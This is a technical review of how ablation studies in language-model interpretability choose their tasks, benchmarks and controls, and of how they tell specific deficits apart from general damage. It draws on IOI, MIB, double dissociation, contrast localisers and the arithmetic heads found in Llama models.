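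Finally, small models can do many of these tasks, and the most thorough methods are practical only in small models. GPT-2 small, with about 120 million parameters, gets 92% of IOI prompts right. Mueller and colleagues could test every edge by exact patching in GPT-2 small and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, but exact patching took too long in larger models.

Researchers also use IOI partly out of habit, because new results on it are easy to compare with earlier ones. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) used IOI on six models from two families, after checking that all six could do the task. In each of the three Qwen2.5 models, ablating one head was enough to do 80% of the possible damage, whereas the three Pythia models required between two and five ablations. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research by running its code, lists earlier studies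 to replicate, and their tasks are fairly representative of those in common use. Besides IOI and greater-than, they include resolving pronouns, checking that brackets balance, finding the largest number in a list and naming a function's arguments in Python documentation. They also include completing acronyms, which is unusual because it requires several tokens in a row.

### Published benchmarks

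The published benchmarks in ablation studies vary much more in length and format.

| Benchmark | Typical item | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she make? | Target (mathematics) |
| MBPP | Write a short Python function from a one-sentence description, such as finding the elements that two lists share | Target (code) |
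| HumanEval | Complete a Python function from its first line and a description, such as checking whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance | Target (code) |
| WMDP | Four-option questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Target (dangerous knowledge) |
| Theory-of-mind stories | Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? | Target (tracking beliefs) |
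| Needle-in-a-haystack | Find one planted sentence, such as the code to a safe, in a very long unrelated text | Target (retrieval) |
| MMLU | Four-option exam questions in 57 subjects | Control, sometimes target |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible of four endings to a description of an everyday event | Control |
| BoolQ | Read a passage and answer a yes-or-no question about it | Control |
| ARC | Four-option school science questions, such as how a tiger gets its stripes | Control, sometimes target |
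| GLUE | Nine older language tests, such as deciding whether a film review is positive | Control |

These benchmarks are appealing partly because readers know them. Anyone who has seen a model's published scores can judge the size of a 41-point drop on GSM8K, but would learn very little from a drop of 2.3 in a logit difference. The scoring is also ready-made. For GSM8K, a program compares the final number with the right one, and for MBPP and HumanEval, it runs the model's code on test cases. Bair and colleagues used an existing evaluation program for both mathematics and code, so they could run the same tests on six models from two families.

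When there is no suitable benchmark, researchers have to invent one, and the result can be very narrow. To look for heads responsible for swearing, Bair and colleagues wrote 12 prompts and counted the words in the model's replies that appeared on a list of profanities. All 12 prompts ask for information about swear words, such as which ones to filter out of blog comments. Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B reduced the count by 80%. But the count would also have dropped a lot if the model had started to refuse such requests or to replace letters with asterisks, so it's hard to tell from this test alone whether the heads are involved in swearing in conversation.

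Published benchmarks also rarely come with counterfactuals, so most studies that use them replace a component's output with zero or an average instead of patching. Gradient methods such as EAP are awkward to apply too, because they need a measure that changes smoothly with the model's activity. A coding benchmark, for example, gives only a pass-or-fail result for the finished program, after the model has chosen perhaps a hundred tokens.

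To make patching possible on word problems, Kisako and colleagues paired each GSM8K problem with a copy that has different numbers, taken from the GSM-Plus benchmark. Their prompt gives the problem followed by "The answer is", and they score the next token. This changes the task, because the model has to produce the answer to the duck problem, 18, without writing any working. In Gemma-2-2B, one of their five models, every digit is a separate token, so at most the "1" is scored.

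Researchers choose control tasks mostly by convention. Bair and colleagues average scores on HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC and MMLU to measure general ability, so if ablating a head hurt performance on science questions, they would count that as collateral damage. Other researchers use ARC as the target, and the same head would be one they were looking for.

### How MIB chose its tasks

Mueller and colleagues released *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, in 2025 to compare localisation methods. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied both extensively. They also chose two multiple-choice tasks that researchers had not studied extensively, because they worried that methods would improve only on a narrow set of prompts if everyone kept using the same tasks.

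One of the multiple-choice tasks consists of simple questions about colour. The model is told that a box is brown and has to pick the box's colour from four options. Since the answer is in the prompt, the task requires no outside knowledge, only the ability to find the right option and give its letter. The other task is ARC, in its original Easy and Challenge sets. This was the first study of ARC to intervene on a model's internals.

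The four models cover a range of sizes and families, and include GPT-2 small because so much earlier work used it. Their accuracies, when free to produce any token, show how much the choice of model limits the choice of task:

| Model | IOI | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 92% | 95% | 89% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 100% | 74% | 62% | 79% | 59% |
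| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 30% | 33% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 3% |

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues ran a public competition on MIB, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), and focused on combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Only 11 of the 24 combinations in the table qualify, and IOI is the only task GPT-2 small can do. The arithmetic results cover only Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into digits, which spreads most answers over several tokens.

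Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, does worst at IOI, even though the task is easy. This is probably because "John gave a drink to" has other sensible continuations, such as "the", but only "Mary" counts as correct. The model is still included in the IOI results, presumably because the circuit measures compare the right answer with only one alternative.

Each prompt in MIB has a fixed set of counterfactuals. For the colour questions, these can change the object, the colour, the order of the options or their labels. ARC questions don't share a template, so MIB changes only the order and labels of the options, not the scientific content.

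MIB uses two areas as measures, one rewarding performance and the other closeness to the full model, calculated over circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the model's edges. Because the scale is linear, circuits with more than a fifth of the edges account for about four-fifths of the area. Suppose a method's circuits reproduce none of the model's behaviour up to 5% of the edges, then match it perfectly from 10% onwards. The method's distance from the model would be about 0.07, much better than the roughly 0.75 that random circuits get. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a few components perform the task.

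The IOI test set used for the ranking is private and contains names, objects and sentence patterns that are not in the public data. This guards against circuits that work only for particular words, but it doesn't test whether a circuit for two-digit sums plays any role in other arithmetic.

The competition results suggest that localisation gets harder as tasks become more realistic. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arad and colleagues report best distances of 0.00 for arithmetic, 0.01 for IOI, 0.09 for the colour questions, 0.11 for ARC Easy and 0.18 for ARC Challenge. The amount of data may explain part of this, since there were only 110 colour questions for finding a circuit. But ARC Challenge had more than 1,100, and none of the new competition entries in the results has a score for it.

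A separate part of MIB targets intermediate steps rather than whole tasks. For example, adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1. If researchers have found where the model stores the carry, then replacing it with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should make the model answer 32. None of the methods Mueller and colleagues tried worked well. The results were at chance for Gemma and only slightly encouraging for Llama, so the models may not store a carry in this form.

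### What these choices leave out

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that most circuit methods trace how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains difficult to analyse. Benchmarks such as GSM8K let the model write at length but mark only the final answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), a model with selected heads ablated sometimes went on producing text that looked like reasoning but never reached the phrase "The answer is". In other cases it mixed people and quantities from the worked examples into the new problem. Final-answer marking doesn't distinguish either failure from an arithmetic mistake.

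Tasks with several valid answers are hard to score unless someone can list the answers, as with the years in the greater-than task. Nobody can list all the good summaries of a report. A second model could grade the summaries, but then an ablation that changed their style might also change the grade.

Researchers also avoid tasks that the model does badly, because low scores have little room to fall. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied counting in long texts. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they were right only 13% to 29% of the time before any ablation. Ablating the selected heads lowered the scores at some settings, but the difference from ablating random heads was weak and inconsistent, partly because the scores were already so low. Because researchers avoid such tasks, most of the evidence concerns tasks that are easy for models with eight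 billion parameters or fewer. Outside researchers cannot ablate the strongest current models, because the companies that make them don't release the weights.

This leaves little evidence about which parts of a model do the work that makes it most useful or worrying. The usual tasks exclude long-form writing, research mathematics, software projects that span many files, and planning with tools over many steps. Even the coding benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval test only single short functions.

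### Recent attempts to go further

One way to study a long answer is to treat each of its few most important tokens as a separate small task. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, did this for logic puzzles in which the model writes out each step. Most tokens were almost certain, and the rest mainly marked three decisions: which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. For each decision, patching in about 3% of the attention heads restored most of the model's normal behaviour.

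Ablating these heads sharply reduced performance on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two published tests of deduction, while ablating the same number of random heads had little effect. Performance on MMLU also fell, though less. The ablated models could still write in the right format, which makes a general breakdown in producing text less likely.

The method still depends on templates. Nguyen and colleagues found the heads with artificial puzzles in which letters stand for facts, and the prompts in each pair had the same length. They also fed the model the correct reasoning up to each decision instead of letting it write its own, so they could not tell which heads help a model recover from a mistake.

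*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* applies a similar approach to models that reason before they answer. It scores whether the model retrieves the right next item while reasoning, as well as whether the final count is correct. On this measure, ablating enough of the selected heads did more harm than ablating random heads from the same layers.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, started with a narrow task in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence of a fixed length ending in a given word. Part of the model compares the current position with the target length and estimates how much is left. They then searched ordinary text for other places where the model uses this mechanism, and found a variety of tasks, including some where the model has to infer the length from context. Few localisation studies test so directly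 how far a result on one task extends, and most use much smaller models.

Agents are a harder case because each action changes what the model sees next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it browsed live websites. At each step the model had to choose from a list of possible actions, but in 32.6% of 2,071 cases it invented one, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

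They tried to build counterfactuals by deleting the action the model had correctly chosen from the list. The model then invented an action only 38% of the time, and after a single step the two runs were no longer comparable. Adjusting sets of components did not help much either. The best of many combinations, which strengthened all the heads in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLPs, corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

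Shifting the whole residual stream in one direction corrected 85% and spoiled 7%, although a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the benefit. The stream therefore contains information about the failure, even though no small set of components seems responsible for it. The source of a correct action also varied. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same item earlier, and when Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of actions, the model recovered the item from its own history.

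## How is a specific deficit told apart from general damage?

An ablation can lower a score because the model has lost one ability, or because it now does everything worse. The two are easy to confuse, even in a machine that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors that was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

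"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checking whether each of three games still started. Removal had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped all three games for another 1,560. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these stopped only Donkey Kong, so by the usual reasoning they are "Donkey Kong transistors".

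Engineers designed the chip years before Donkey Kong existed, so none of its transistors can have been designed for that game. Each belongs to a small circuit with a general job, such as adding two binary digits. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while starting up. Breaking that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the instruction is specific to that game. Testing a fourth game that also uses it would reveal the mistake.

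The problem is the choice of tasks, because each game combines many operations and three games are too few to separate them. Better statistics would not have helped, since the simulation is deterministic and the same transistor stops the same game every time. Jonas and Kording suggest making the chip repeat a single mathematical operation at every step. If one program only added numbers and another only copied them, a transistor that stopped only the first would probably belong to the adder. Even then, they say, knowing where a function is located is only an early step towards understanding how the chip computes.

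GSM8K tests more than arithmetic, since the model has to read a word problem, plan the steps, calculate and write out the working.

Language models also have parts like the 1,560 transistors that stopped every game. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 1% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-7B, choosing those that mattered most across English, Chinese and French. The model's perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and Qwen2.5 has only about 150,000 tokens, so the damaged model did worse than guessing at random. It would have shown a severe deficit on any benchmark, whatever capability the benchmark was meant to measure. Zeroing parameters that mattered mainly for one language, by contrast,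 left the model working overall.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced the same problem when studying brain damage. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces their best-known answer to Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955, Teuber considered damage to the temporal lobes that impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This pattern, called a single dissociation, could mean that the temporal lobes handle sight and not touch, or that they handle both and the visual task is easier to disrupt. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but cannot run, even though walking also depends on the knee.

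Teuber's solution was to look for a lesion elsewhere with the opposite effect. If one lesion impairs sight but spares touch, and another impairs touch but spares sight, then one task being more fragile can't explain both results. This pair of results is called a double dissociation. The standard example, according to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023), is that damage to Broca's area impairs the production of speech, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it.

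Davies describes two patients with opposite memory deficits, the second of whom changed a theory. After surgery, a patient known as HM could no longer form new long-term memories, but he could still repeat six digits in order. This fitted the dominant view of the 1960s, that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Then researchers tested KF, who had a head injury and, given two digits, could recall only the first. He still learned new material normally, so there had to be another route into long-term memory.

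The evidence for the five maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B is a single dissociation. But removing L1H29, a head that serves many tasks, also lowered mathematics scores far more than general test scores, so general damage in this model can look like a mainly mathematical deficit. Finding other heads whose removal lowers general test scores but not mathematics scores would help to rule out general damage as the explanation for the five heads' effect. Studies that ablate only one type of layer in hybrid models also lack this reverse comparison.

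A double dissociation also has to be defined carefully. Suppose two ablations, A and B, give these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After ablation A | 95% | 70% |
| After ablation B | 10% | 30% |

The model does better on task 1 after A and better on task 2 after B, which looks like a pair of opposite deficits. But B leaves the model worse at both tasks. Both ablations could have damaged the same system, with B simply doing more damage, if task 1 withstands light damage and then collapses while task 2 declines steadily. Davies credits the psychologist Tim Shallice with the condition that excludes this:

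$$s_A(1) > s_B(1) \quad \text{and} \quad s_A(2) < s_B(2)$$

where $s_A(1)$ is the score on task 1 after ablation A, and both differences are larger than chance would produce. If the two tasks draw on a single resource, and losing more of it never helps, the more heavily damaged model can't be better at either task. The comparison therefore has to be between the two ablations on the same task, and not between two tasks after the same ablation.

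### Double dissociations without modules

A double dissociation between two tasks doesn't imply that they depend on separate parts of a system, or modules, though researchers have often taken it as evidence that they do. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) gives a simple example. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Nobody concludes that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Both foods use nearly all of the same system and differ in some small chemical detail.

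Backups can also produce a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same parts. Chater imagines people who stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the other but can't write, while someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. The tasks differ only in which substitutes are available. Language models have backup components too, so ablation can make two tasks look separate when they normally use the same components.

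Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes in detail how David Plaut demonstrated the problem in 1995 with an artificial neural network that read words. Plaut wanted to explain why one patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. The network learned 40 words by converting letters to meanings and meanings to sounds, with "clean-up" units that corrected imprecise meanings. Although all the words went through the same network, removing connections near the letters mainly harmed abstract words, and removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete words.

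Bullinaria replies that the result is real but the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections. The two damaged parts therefore contributed differently to the two kinds of word, whether or not they are called modules.

Bullinaria also warns that in a small network, a single connection can matter so much that removing it arbitrarily impairs one task more than another. With 30 units in the middle layer, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancelled. With 100 units this was rare. In his simulations, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew. Language models may still have this problem despite their size, because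 a few of Llama's 1,024 heads have very large effects.

Malharin and colleagues repeated Plaut's test in a simpler network, which had only letter units, meaning units and two sets of connections. They trained ten versions on 80 words and made ten copies of each, giving 100 simulated patients. They then randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections from letters to meanings. Most patients were worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some were worse at concrete words. Both deficits came from damage to the same set of connections and differed only in which connections were removed. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only a deficit for concrete words.

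A researcher who picked one patient from each extreme of the distribution could report a double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett argue this in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, attributing apparent double dissociations in their own network to the two tails of a bell curve. Neurologists can't do much about this, because they have to study the patients they get. A language model researcher can repeat an ablation hundreds of times with different components and look at the whole distribution of results.

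Davies accepts that a double dissociation doesn't logically imply separate modules, but he argues that few researchers ever thought it did. Scientists choose the best available explanation of their evidence, and a double dissociation can make one explanation more likely than another. *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026), a review, likewise says that distributed systems can produce double dissociations without having separable parts. In ablation studies, a double dissociation with a proper cross-over is good evidence that two sets of components contribute differently to two tasks, but much weaker evidence that either set carries out a task alone.

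### Control conditions

A single dissociation can still be informative if the study has good controls. Each of these four controls tests a different alternative explanation:

| Control | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| Ablate equally many random components of the same type, from the same layers | Losing that many components would do the same harm anywhere |
| Ablate equally many components that the search ranked lowest | The ranking has nothing to do with which components matter |
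| Test control tasks that match the target in difficulty and format | The model can no longer read the prompt, answer in the right form or do anything hard |
| Choose the components on one set of prompts and test them on another | The components only seemed to matter on the prompts used to choose them |

One random set isn't enough, because random sets vary in how much harm they do. If the chosen set is no different from $n$ random ones, it still has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of doing the most harm. That chance is 25% with three random sets, and it takes 19 to bring it down to 5%, unless the researchers can pool results from several models.

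Whether the lowest-ranked units make a good control depends on how the units are ranked. Suppose a search ranks units by how much more active they are on hard sums than on easy ones. The units at the bottom are then much more active on easy sums, and they may be very important. A better control uses units whose activity hardly differs between hard and easy sums.

Matching the tasks is harder. A GSM8K answer may require a hundred correct tokens in a row, while a multiple-choice answer requires one. An ablation that makes every token slightly less reliable will therefore lower GSM8K scores far more. If each token is 99% as reliable as before, a single-token answer keeps 99% of its accuracy, but a 100-token answer in which every token has to be right keeps only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. Multiple-choice scores also have less room to fall, because guessing among four options gives 25%. A fair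 control for GSM8K would be a task that involves no calculation but has long written answers and is about equally hard for the intact model.

Researchers also need to compare tasks of the same kind. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* tested whether grammar and other formal language skills use different circuits from reasoning and factual knowledge. Across ten tasks and five models, circuits from the two groups had little overlap, but circuits for different formal tasks also had little overlap with one another, so the low overlap between groups was not enough to suggest a clean division. The division was clearer in a different test, where circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones.

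### Selection by chance

Searching through many components makes it likely that some will seem important by luck. Suppose a researcher tests all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B at the usual 5% significance level, and none of them matters for the task. Each head still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing, so the expected number of false discoveries is

$$1{,}024 \times 0.05 \approx 51$$

Finding 60 "significant" heads would be barely more than the 51 expected by chance. One remedy is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here means requiring a probability below about 0.00005. Another is to retest the significant heads on fresh prompts, where only two or three of the 51 chance results should pass again.

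Ranking the heads and keeping the best few doesn't avoid the problem, because some head always ranks first. If removing any head changes the result on 10 out of 100 problems, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the chance that all ten are losses is $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Among 1,024 useless heads, then, on average one will lower the score by 10 points when removed, even though its expected effect on new problems is zero.

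This kind of luck can't explain the results for the maths heads, because Bair and colleagues measured the heads' effect on the full benchmark, not just on the 100 problems used to choose them. But testing on new problems only protects against chance. If the new problems come from the same template, they won't show whether the components matter for other wordings.

### Studies that use contrast localisers

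Contrast localisers choose units by their activity before any ablation. The method comes from brain imaging, where researchers look for areas that respond more to one kind of stimulus than to a closely matched one. In these studies of language models, a unit is one number in the vector that leaves a layer. Zeroing it erases what all the earlier layers contributed to it, so this is less precise than zeroing the output of one head.

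In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words. They ranked the units by how much more active they were on the sentences, then zeroed up to 1% of units, starting with the highest-ranked, in ten models. Zeroing the top 0.125% lowered scores on three language benchmarks with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With the top 1% zeroed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With random units zeroed instead, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog.

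The units clearly matter, but they may not be specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them can't understand its input and so can't do any task presented in words. This is the same ambiguity as with the transistors that stopped every game. The units were more active for sentences than for equations or computer code, which is some evidence of specificity. A next step would be to ablate them and test the model on bare sums or code. If those scores held up, the case for a language system would be much stronger.

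AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried to find units for two other abilities:

- **Demanding reasoning.** They compared activity on hard and easy arithmetic, then ablated the top 1% of units and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.
- **Theory of mind**, the ability to work out what others believe or want. They compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story involve a wrong picture of the world, but only the first involves a mind. The test was ToMi, a set of short stories about objects that someone moves.

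The expected pattern appeared for reasoning in three of the ten models and for theory of mind in four. The summary chart averages the models that showed the pattern separately from the rest. Grouping the models by their results in this way makes the effect look stronger than it is.

The small number of stimuli may partly explain the weaker results. Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 of these units. If none responded to the contrast, about 6,550 would still pass a test at the 5% level, five times as many as the 1% that the researchers ablate. Ranking the units always produces a top 1%, even from pure noise, and noise affects the ranking much more with ten stories on each side of the contrast than with 240 sentences.

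A follow-up study with some of the same researchers used more models and stricter controls. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with between 3 and 90 billion parameters. They used the same two contrasts and zeroed the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, with 15 random draws per model. They tested each ability on three benchmarks. The models had to write their answers, whereas the earlier study compared the probabilities of the given options.

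Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the *bottom* units did significantly more harm than removing the top or random ones. The results across abilities were even worse for the method, since removing the units found with arithmetic lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the units found with theory-of-mind stories.

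Without the second localiser, a drop in scores on theory-of-mind questions after removing the "theory-of-mind units" could have looked like a specific deficit. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using larger and more varied sets of stimuli, since comparing hard and easy sums covers only a small part of reasoning. They also suspect that units at the output of a layer are too coarse for this purpose.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these problems in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They investigated whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony). They had GPT-5 write 100 stimuli for each of 14 conditions, based on earlier brain-imaging studies. Some pairs are closely matched. In one, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro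 and Ben angrily rejects it. Both versions tell the same story, but one asks what Ben believes about Nora and the other asks how much money he ends up with.

The study used 20 models and eight localisers built from these stimuli. The researchers kept only units that passed a significance test corrected for multiple comparisons, up to 1% of the model. To check the selection, they chose units using 90% of the stimuli and tested them on the remaining 10%, repeating this for ten splits. Three of the localisers passed this check in at least nine splits. As a control, the researchers ablated an equal number of units whose activity hardly differed between the conditions.

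Removing the selected units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on a log-odds scale, or about six percentage points for a model that gets half the questions right. This was only 0.06, or about 1.5 points, more than the drop from removing the control units, which barely responded to the contrast. On pragmatics tasks, the drop was 0.30, which was 0.07 more than with the control units. Removing the control units therefore did roughly three-quarters as much damage as removing the selected units. A study without that control would have reported an effect about four times as large as these differences.

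The excess over the control is small but statistically credible, though it came mainly from three of the eight localisers. It is unclear whether the effect is specific to social reasoning. Removing the units had no credible effect on two tests of general language ability, but a direct comparison of the effects on pragmatics and general language gave a difference of 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.41. Because this interval includes zero, the effect could be the same size on both, even though it was detectable only on pragmatics.

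Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested entity tracking, which requires the model to keep track of things as a text describes changes to them. Performance fell about as much as on the social tasks. This makes sense because answering where Sally will look for her marble requires knowing where the marble was. The units may help models track where things are without having a special role in understanding minds.

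### Lesions that imitate aphasia

All these studies measure a deficit by a drop in score. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) instead classifies the mistakes a damaged model makes, using categories from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If some heads handled grammar and others meaning, ablating each group should produce the corresponding pattern.

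The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who were retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier also learned to recognise the meaningless loops and stray symbols that broken models often produce. They then asked a model for the same story, zeroed each head in turn, and ranked the heads by how much the output resembled the chosen type of aphasia. They removed heads in that order until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%, then restored any heads that weren't needed.

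The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, across 11 models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type). In Llama-2-13B-chat, for example, removing 101 heads turned the Cinderella story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", though the model could still respond that it knew the story. On the task used for the search, this appears to locate grammar in those heads.

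The result did not carry over to other tasks. The researchers tested the models with Broca or Wernicke lesions on the other narrative task and five more writing prompts. Only 1 of the 184 scorable answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The lesions instead caused general damage. A typical answer from a damaged model had 2.7 of 19 features of aphasia, compared with none before, and the number of correct answers to 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4.

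The classifier's unfamiliarity with the new prompts can't explain this failure. The researchers also calculated a single vector from the difference between patients' and healthy speakers' transcripts and added it to the residual stream of intact models. The classifier detected the intended type in 67 of these models' 153 answers to new prompts.

The two kinds of lesion also shared many heads. In a typical pair, 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the other, about three times as many as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more like Broca's aphasia, it usually made the answer more like Wernicke's too (median rank correlation 0.93), which is close to the opposite of a double dissociation.

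The study nevertheless concludes that language functions can be isolated to discrete circuits. A simpler explanation is that the search fitted each lesion to one particular answer. It tried many combinations of heads on a single prompt and stopped when the output crossed a threshold, so it could easily have found one that produced the intended kind of nonsense by chance. The lesions were also fragile. For 83% of the heads in a typical lesion, restoring that head alone removed the intended effect, usually leaving meaningless output rather than normal speech.

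## What has ablation found for mathematics and code?

Ablation has produced its clearest positive results for arithmetic. Several teams have found that a handful of attention heads matter far more for arithmetic than the rest, and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models they agree on two of these heads. The two heads seem to fetch the numbers, which is a narrower job than the label "mathematics" suggests. The evidence for code is patchier.

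### A few heads matter far more than the rest

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, tested two LLaMA2 models on sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to". They made counterfactuals by replacing the word for the operation, as in "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and patched in one component's output at a time. Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect on the answer, and those heads attended mainly to the numbers and the operator. Replacing the outputs of the key heads and MLPs with their averages cut accuracy by around 70%.

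*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) zeroed each of Llama-7B's 1,024 attention heads in turn and measured accuracy on 1,600 two-digit arithmetic problems. Removing any one of 976 heads lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, and only three heads lowered it by 10 points or more when removed. Removing the most important head, L17H22, cut accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Removing L14H19 cut average accuracy over the four operations by 12 points but accuracy on addition by only 4, so even within arithmetic, a head can matter more for some operations than others.

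### Finding the heads with fewer tests

Testing every head once takes 1,024 evaluations in a model of this size. A greedy search for five heads repeats this after each removal, so it takes 5,120. Bair and colleagues use only 100 to 400 because they remove many heads at once.

If only one of the model's 1,024 heads mattered, ten tests would be enough to find it. Each head would get a ten-digit binary number, and each test would remove every head with a 1 in a particular place. The model would fail only when the important head was removed, so the pattern of failures would give that head's number. In a real model, removing half the heads would break the model, and several heads matter to different degrees. Bair and colleagues therefore remove a random 1% to 5% of the heads in each evaluation and use regression to work out which ones caused the low scores.

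Let $y_i$ be the score in the $i$-th of $R$ evaluations, and let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if head $j$ was off in that evaluation and 0 if it was on. The method estimates the effect $x_j$ of removing each head by solving

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2R}\,\big\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how poorly the estimated effects explain the scores, where $\beta_0$ represents the score of the intact model. The second term penalises the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This method is Lasso regression. The heads with the most negative estimates seem to do the most harm when removed.

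The method relies on two assumptions. The first is sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much. If this holds, the number of evaluations needed grows roughly as $k\log(N/k)$, where $k$ is the number of important heads and $N$ is the total. For five heads out of 1,024, this is about 27, before multiplying by an unknown constant. The second is additivity, meaning that removing two heads together should reduce performance by about the sum of the reductions from removing each one separately.

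Sparsity is consistent with earlier findings on arithmetic. Additivity can't hold for every pair of heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing either L1H29 or L1H31 alone lowers the GSM8K score by about 77 points. If these effects were additive, removing both would lower the score from 78.5% to −76%. Bair and colleagues claim additivity only as an approximation for the few heads specific to a task, and they treat interactions between heads as noise.

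*ProxySPEX* (2025) estimates those interactions rather than ignoring them. In one experiment, it was used to choose which heads of Llama 3.1 8B to keep within a block of three layers, using history questions from MMLU. The heads it chose preserved more accuracy than those chosen by the Lasso, and interactions accounted for a larger share of the effects in deeper layers. For finding maths heads, however, the simpler method seems to be enough. When Bair and colleagues ran both, removing the five heads chosen by ProxySPEX lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, and removing those chosen by their own method lowered it by 41.1. They gave ProxySPEX only 500 evaluations, a tenth of what its developers had used, but they also specified which three layers to search.

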